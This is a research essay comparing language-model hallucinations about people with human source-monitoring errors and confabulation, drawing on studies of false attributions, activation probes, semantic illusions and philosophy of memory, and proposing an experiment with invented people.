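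The study can't show whether naming a source helped or hurt overall, because it did not include the same questions without the request. The other three assistants rarely made false claims about their sources, so the effect must depend on the product. Researchers could run that comparison with questions about people and count false details separately from false attributions, since a prompt might reduce false details but increase false attributions.

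Assistants also drew the wrong conclusion when a named source had nothing relevant. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A similar error could harm someone who asks what the local newspaper wrote about their acquittal. If the search misses the article, the chatbot should say that it found nothing, because failing to find an article is not evidence that the acquittal never happened.

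## Where the comparison with human memory holds and where it fails

Neither people nor language models seem to store a label recording where each fact came from. Both can treat a familiar name as a sign that they know about the person, and both fill gaps with plausible details. People also make fewer source errors when someone asks them about the source, so models should too if the comparison with human memory is a good one.

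### Missing source labels

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, use the psychologists' term "source amnesia" for a model's failure to keep track of where its information came from. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores, animals that eat dead organic matter, and then to cite a source. It cited a paper that doesn't exist, then summarised it.

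This is weak evidence that the model had lost a source. Many pages describe detritivores, and a biology teacher could describe them well without remembering where they first read about them. The model's more serious mistake was making up a reference, which could be another case of filling a gap.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that a model's activations can carry information about the origin of facts, in this case when the model learned them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar datasets about named entities in sequence. When they averaged the activations for each dataset, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A probe could distinguish entities learned early from those learned late with about 90% accuracy, including entities it had not been trained on. After more fine-tuning, the model could report an entity's training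 stage with about 80% accuracy. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain the result.

So the strongest version of the claim is wrong, and the corrected version is closer to how human memory works. People also lack source labels and infer a source from clues such as when they learned something. But a training stage is a very coarse clue. Identifying one of six stages takes about 2.6 bits, while identifying one of a billion documents takes about 30. Developers also usually shuffle pre-training documents, so timing would rarely separate a newspaper report from a novel.

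### Familiar names

If models treat familiarity as knowledge, they should invent facts most readily when a name is familiar but the requested facts are missing. This prediction holds reasonably well for models that sometimes refuse to answer. Steering Gemma 4 towards "familiar" made it write biographies of athletes who don't exist, and Claude's error about Andrej Karpathy seems to be an example of the same error occurring without steering.

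The likeness doesn't extend to models that never refuse to answer. The largest Bielik model was wrong most often about the names it recognised least, because it answered whether or not a name was familiar. Even for Claude and Gemma, nobody has separated the effect of a name appearing often in training from the effect of having stored facts about the person, the way Jacoby's experiments did for people.

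### Filling gaps with plausible details

*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with memory loss after damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married and has four children. He also says he has been married for four months, but it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says, also falsely, that they are adopted.

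Henry's answers look much like a chatbot's blended biography. They combine two true facts with a false one, and a second false statement makes the first false one fit with the rest. Models also build on their earlier mistakes, though they can do so without anyone challenging the first answer.

*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* offers a common explanation for such errors, based on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive. One can write the basic idea as

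$$P(\text{detail}\mid\text{evidence})\propto P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{detail})\,P(\text{detail}).$$

The last term is what one would expect without any evidence. If the evidence fits every possible detail equally well, only this expectation is left. The paper compares human hallucinations with the errors of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. When a recording is unclear, Whisper can write words nobody spoke. The paper cautions that Whisper does not literally carry out this calculation.

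Typical details in a biography fit the same pattern, so this is the best supported of the four similarities. It is also the least informative about source monitoring, because any system that learns what usually comes next will produce typical details when it has no better information, whether or not it can monitor where they came from.

Lists of related words are a more demanding test, because the person or model has to reject a word that fits the theme but wasn't on the list. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested models' recognition on 12 of the lists that psychologists use to produce false memories. People mistakenly recognize the missing theme word about 70% of the time on these lists. Smaller models made some errors, but larger ones were nearly perfect. However, the lists were in the models' input, so the models could check each test word against the text, and a person who could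 look back at the list would also do well.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports the opposite result for a different kind of model, one that turns text into vectors for search. The researchers set a similarity threshold of 0.82. At that threshold, the model accepted no unrelated words but accepted the theme word for 58.3% of 24 lists, which they compare with a human rate of about 55%.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the model's 58.3% is 14 of 24 lists, and one list more or less would move the figure by four points. The 55% also comes from a recall test, in which Roediger and McDermott's students wrote the word down from memory. People accept the word more often on recognition tests, which are closer to what the model did. The experiment does show that a system can make this error using only a measure of similarity, without first thinking of the word "sleep" and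 later mistaking that thought for a word it heard.

### Asking about the source

Asking people about sources removed the misinformation effect in Lindsay and Johnson's experiments. The closest work on models is Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair experiment, in which most models were poor at telling their own words from the user's after a delay. Copying errors don't explain the poor results. Without feedback, the models named the right source for only 79.1% of the user's words that they had copied correctly, even though most models tended to answer "the user".

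One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations, and claimed them all in the other 24. It gave the same answer for all its own words in a conversation, whereas people weigh the clues in each memory. But *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) notes that people's source memory can also suffer when their own material closely resembles someone else's, and the two lists in this test, both of single English words, were very similar.

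None of this directly tests the prediction. Lindsay and Johnson compared a source question with a yes/no question about the same objects. Ranjan and colleagues asked only about sources, so they measured how well models answer such questions, not whether the questions make other answers more accurate. To test that, researchers would need two biographies of each person, one written in the usual way and one in which the model first has to state what kind of document each detail came from. The EBU found that Gemini named broadcasters whose pages it had not used, which suggests that some models would invent the documents as well.

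### No occasion to remember

When people work out where a memory came from, they try to recall the occasion that produced it, such as reading the newspaper or talking to a friend at a party. Training gives a model no such occasion to recall. If a fact appears on 500 pages in the training data, there may be no single source for the model to recover, even in principle.

The comparison is harder to apply to invented details. A model that makes up a prison term while writing a biography is not remembering something it imagined earlier, so it has nothing to misattribute. It can make a human-like error only later in the conversation, once the prison term is part of the text.

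The simulation theory of human memory makes this difference less sharp. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) defends this theory, which holds that remembering is a reliable way of imagining one's past. A person could then remember an event without having kept any information from the original experience. If so, a model's answer could count as something like remembering even without a stored episode, but the model would still have little basis for naming a source.

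### Who says "I don't know"

A confabulating patient has lost part of a memory that once worked, including a check that a model inventing a biography may never have had. A base model normally guesses, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals seem to come largely from fine-tuning.

Patients are often more selective than language models. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, patients don't confabulate every time their memory fails, and they tend to admit ignorance on questions that healthy people can't answer either. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes an exception, patient C, who had a severe memory disorder usually linked to heavy drinking and poor diet. He had a raised confabulation score on questions about his past that people normally answer with "I don't know", as did an earlier patient, AB. Schnider also accepts that a wish to fill gaps explains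 some of the false statements patients make in conversation, though not the behaviour of those who act on them.

When healthy people can't answer a question, they can also indicate why. "I don't remember" suggests that the information is stored but can't be retrieved, and "I don't know" suggests that it was never stored. *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know* investigates whether people use the two replies this way for news events. Developers usually train models to give one kind of refusal for both situations.

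Models also differ from people in how they use evidence. When someone judges that a memory must be real because it is vivid, they are using the vividness as a clue, but a model may not use the information that a probe reads from its activations. For example, the chat models that registered invented names internally answered anyway. Similarly, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that their model could learn to report when it had encountered an entity, but this is not evidence that a model uses that information when it writes about someone.

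### Guessing

The simplest alternative to the source-monitoring account is that invented details are statistically predictable guesses. Kalai and colleagues derived a minimum error rate without assuming that models confuse sources. Guessing may be enough to explain invented details about a private citizen such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

The guessing account does less well with people who have a public record. Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on child abuse cases, as a convicted child abuser. Guessing from what is typical of German journalists would hardly ever produce that error, so some detail from his own articles, stored or retrieved, must have shaped it. The guessing account also explains little when a model has stored the right fact but fails to recall it.

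### Bullshit

Some philosophers prefer the word "bullshit" to "confabulation." In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who cares what the truth is and hides it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student who pads an essay to sound well read is bullshitting even if some of the sentences are true.

The case for applying the term "bullshit" to chatbots is stronger than it may sound, because a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" both suggest that something unusual happens only when the sentence is false. On this view, a reader should distrust the accurate parts of a biography as much as the rest, because the model didn't produce them because they were accurate. Defenders of the term don't have to claim that a chatbot intends to mislead anyone, since bullshit in its weaker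 form requires only a lack of concern for the truth.

Lack of concern for the truth isn't enough to define bullshitting, because a stone has no concern for the truth either. One proposal is to count a model as bullshitting if it answers a factual question without any step that assesses whether the answer is true. This can be tested without deciding whether models have attitudes. A system that checks each claim against documents before showing it to the user would not qualify. A model with refusal features that respond to unfamiliar names would be in between, because it has a check, but one based on the name rather than the claim.

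The term's main weakness is that it applies equally to every sentence a model writes. It gives a good reason for caution but can't help predict which details in a biography will be false, or explain why the false ones so often come from the person's surroundings.

### Semantic illusions

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed sorting wrong answers by whether the model can answer correctly when asked differently. They reworded each question, changed the instructions and varied how randomly the model picked its words. If any version produced the correct answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion, after the question about how many animals Moses took onto the Ark. They reserved "confabulation" for errors that persisted in every version without any sign of doubt.

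| Label | Correct answer under some version | Doubt expressed under some version | Share of errors | Share when one instruction invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Yes | Either | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | Yes | 2% | 32% |
| Confabulation | No | No | 36% | 4% |

*Labels for wrong answers to short factual questions, using ten rewordings, from Kim and colleagues.*

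The fall from 36% to 4% is encouraging for people who write prompts, but it is easy to misread. A question leaves the confabulation group as soon as the model expresses doubt under a single version, even if it gave a confident wrong answer under all the others.

The division does predict which errors researchers can fix. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations they flagged. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. By definition, rewording doesn't help with a confabulation, so the result could be circular. Kim and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the methods saw only the original question and the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything.

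A larger worry is that the model may sometimes be right by luck. Suppose a question has ten equally plausible answers and the model has stored nothing. If it guessed independently on ten rewordings, it would be right at least once about 65% of the time, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$, and the error would count as a semantic illusion. Correct answers were fairly rare in this group. For a typical question, Gemma 3 12B was right on about 17% of 30 rewordings and Llama 3.1 8B on about 13%. Luck can't explain everything, because most answers to the test questions are harder to guess than one in ten. The researchers could measure the effect of luck by asking about invented people and picking the "correct" answers at random.

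*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines "confabulation" differently, as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right protein variant, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The paper calls this a confabulation, but under Kim's definition it is a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes gives the right answer. Figures for "confabulation" from the two lines of research therefore can't be compared.

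Kim's semantic illusions have something in common with the errors of Jacoby's distracted students, who had probably stored the information they needed but failed to use it. But the students failed to recall where they had seen a name, whereas a reworded trivia question tests only whether the model can retrieve the fact.

### Confabulating or misremembering

A mostly true biography doesn't fit any of these labels neatly. Philosophers of memory have argued about a similar case in people. As Michaelian recounts, the philosopher Robins classifies memory errors by whether the memory is accurate and whether it draws on information retained from the event. A person who remembers hearing "sleep" in a list of related words that didn't include it is misremembering, because they kept the theme of the list but got a detail wrong. Remembering an event that never happened is confabulating, because the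 person kept nothing from it.

Michaelian objects that Robins's scheme has no category for a confabulation that happens to be true. A patient who makes up a visit from his brother is doing the same thing whether or not the brother really came. Robins's scheme would class the true one as relearning, her term for an accurate belief that comes from something other than the original experience, such as a diary. Michaelian also points out that a trace of the real event can survive in an obvious confabulation. A patient might correctly report talking to his wife yesterday but make up the topic, the place and everything else.

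He therefore replaces retention with reliability, which is whether the process tends to produce accurate memories. Misremembering is an occasional error by a reliable process, and confabulation is the output of an unreliable one, true or false. (To deal with diaries, he adds a third condition, that the person contributes some of the content.)

The invented biography of Ada Fjordwick, the journalist from Bergen, shows how the two schemes come apart.

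| Detail | What the model had stored | Robins | Michaelian |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a journalist (true) | The fact | Remembering | Remembering, if the model is usually right about occupations |
| A court convicted her of fraud (false) | Her reports on fraud trials | Misremembering | Misremembering, if the model usually gets people's roles right |
| She studied in Oslo (false) | Nothing | Confabulation | Confabulation, if such guesses are usually wrong |
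| The same, had it been true | Nothing | Relearning | True confabulation |

*The two classifications applied to an invented example.*

Applied to a whole biography, Michaelian's test gives different results for different people. The largest Bielik model was usually right about the best-known names in Brzezinka's study and nearly always wrong about the least-known. An invented title in a mostly true biography of a famous footballer would then be misremembering, and most of what the model wrote about an obscure writer would be confabulation. ChatGPT got Holmen's home town right, but that might be a true confabulation if the model merely guessed a large Norwegian city. When an answer mixes retained facts with guesses, each claim needs its own label.

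Michaelian also distinguishes errors in source monitoring from errors in constructing a memory. In some experiments, people imagine being lost in a shopping mall as a child and later remember it as real. He calls this a source-monitoring error because they imagined the event as intended and only later mistook it for a memory. He contrasts this with the case of SD, a former runner with a severe head injury. Asked what he had done the day before, SD replied that he had won a race and received a piece of meat, which was put on his right knee. He had once injured that knee in a race. Michaelian argues that in SD's case the fault lies first in the process that puts the memory together.

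Holmen's case is more like SD's than like the mall experiments. ChatGPT produced the false story while answering a question about a real person's life, not earlier in response to a request for fiction. If Michaelian is right, a model can confabulate without failing at source monitoring, and better monitoring would only catch the error after the model had made it.

### Do human terms mislead?

The best-known argument for the word "confabulation" comes from medicine. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer it because a model constructs mistaken accounts influenced by what it has learned and by the context. They concede that the word is less familiar and less vivid than "hallucination".

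Confabulation often follows damage to the right half of the brain, which they say leaves the left half to interpret the world literally and overconfidently. They compare language models to this unchecked left half, and a human supervisor to the missing right half. They expect that several specialised models will eventually work together as the parts of a brain do.

Any such term invites people to treat a program as a damaged mind, and it can make an error seem like something that happened to the model, even though a company chose to release the model. Smith and colleagues reply that they don't attribute human traits or feelings to models, and that a precise metaphor misleads less than a loose one. This is a fair defence of the word, but a weaker defence of the comparison with brain hemispheres, since nothing in a language model corresponds to either hemisphere. Having a doctor check a chatbot's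 medical advice would also be sensible without any theory of the brain. The same objection applies to "bullshit", since that word also describes something people do.

A term from human psychology can also seem to explain a model's error when it doesn't. Berberette and colleagues discuss tests in which GPT-4 correctly identified 17,077 as prime in March 2023 but got it wrong in June. They speculate that this could be a recency effect, the tendency of people to remember the last items on a list best. But OpenAI could have changed the model in many ways in those three months, and calling the error a recency effect doesn't help identify which change mattered. Human terms are more useful when they lead to a testable prediction. The source-monitoring account, for example, implies that a false accusation should come from a particular document.

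### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, propose a direct comparison in which people and models receive misleading or ambiguous cues about things they learned long ago. They expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague, but they have not published results. Confirming this prediction would not show whether models confuse their sources, because a vague prompt should increase errors whether a model has confused its sources or knows nothing about the subject.

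Psychologists separate these possibilities by testing memory for an item and memory for its source on the same material. Researchers could do this with a model by inventing 3,000 people. For 1,000 of them, a court register in the training text reports that the person defrauded a charity, chosen at random from 500. For another 1,000, the same sentence appears only in a novel. The remaining 1,000 have ordinary biographies with no crime. The researchers then fine-tune the model to write biographies that rely on registers and ignore novels, using a separate set of people.

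The people from the novels are the crucial group. The researchers would ask the model for a biography of each person, have it pick from a list the charity linked to that person, and then ask whether the link came from a register or a novel.

| Explanation | Picks the right charity | Names the right kind of source | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ignorance | At chance | At chance | Any crime is a typical one, and seldom involves the right charity |
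| The source is lost | Often | At chance | Often reports the novel's crime as fact |
| Source-monitoring failure | Often | Often | Often reports the novel's crime as fact |
| Successful monitoring | Often | Often | Leaves the crime out |

*Predicted results for people whose crimes appear only in novels.*

A model that had stored nothing would name the right charity for about two people in 1,000, so if 300 biographies named the right one, ignorance could not be the reason. The people whose documents mention no crime would show how often the model invents one from nothing.

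The question about registers and novels is meant to distinguish a lost source from a monitoring failure, but a model might fail it only because it has never learned to answer it. The researchers should therefore train the model to name sources for some of the people and test it on the rest, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with training stages. They could also look for a direction in the activations that separates the two sources, and steer along it while the model writes. If steering towards "novel" removed the false convictions, the model would have had usable information about the source but given it too little weight.

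Slocum and colleagues ran a similar experiment with warnings on false documents, but they did not test whether a model could later recall the warning without the document in its context.
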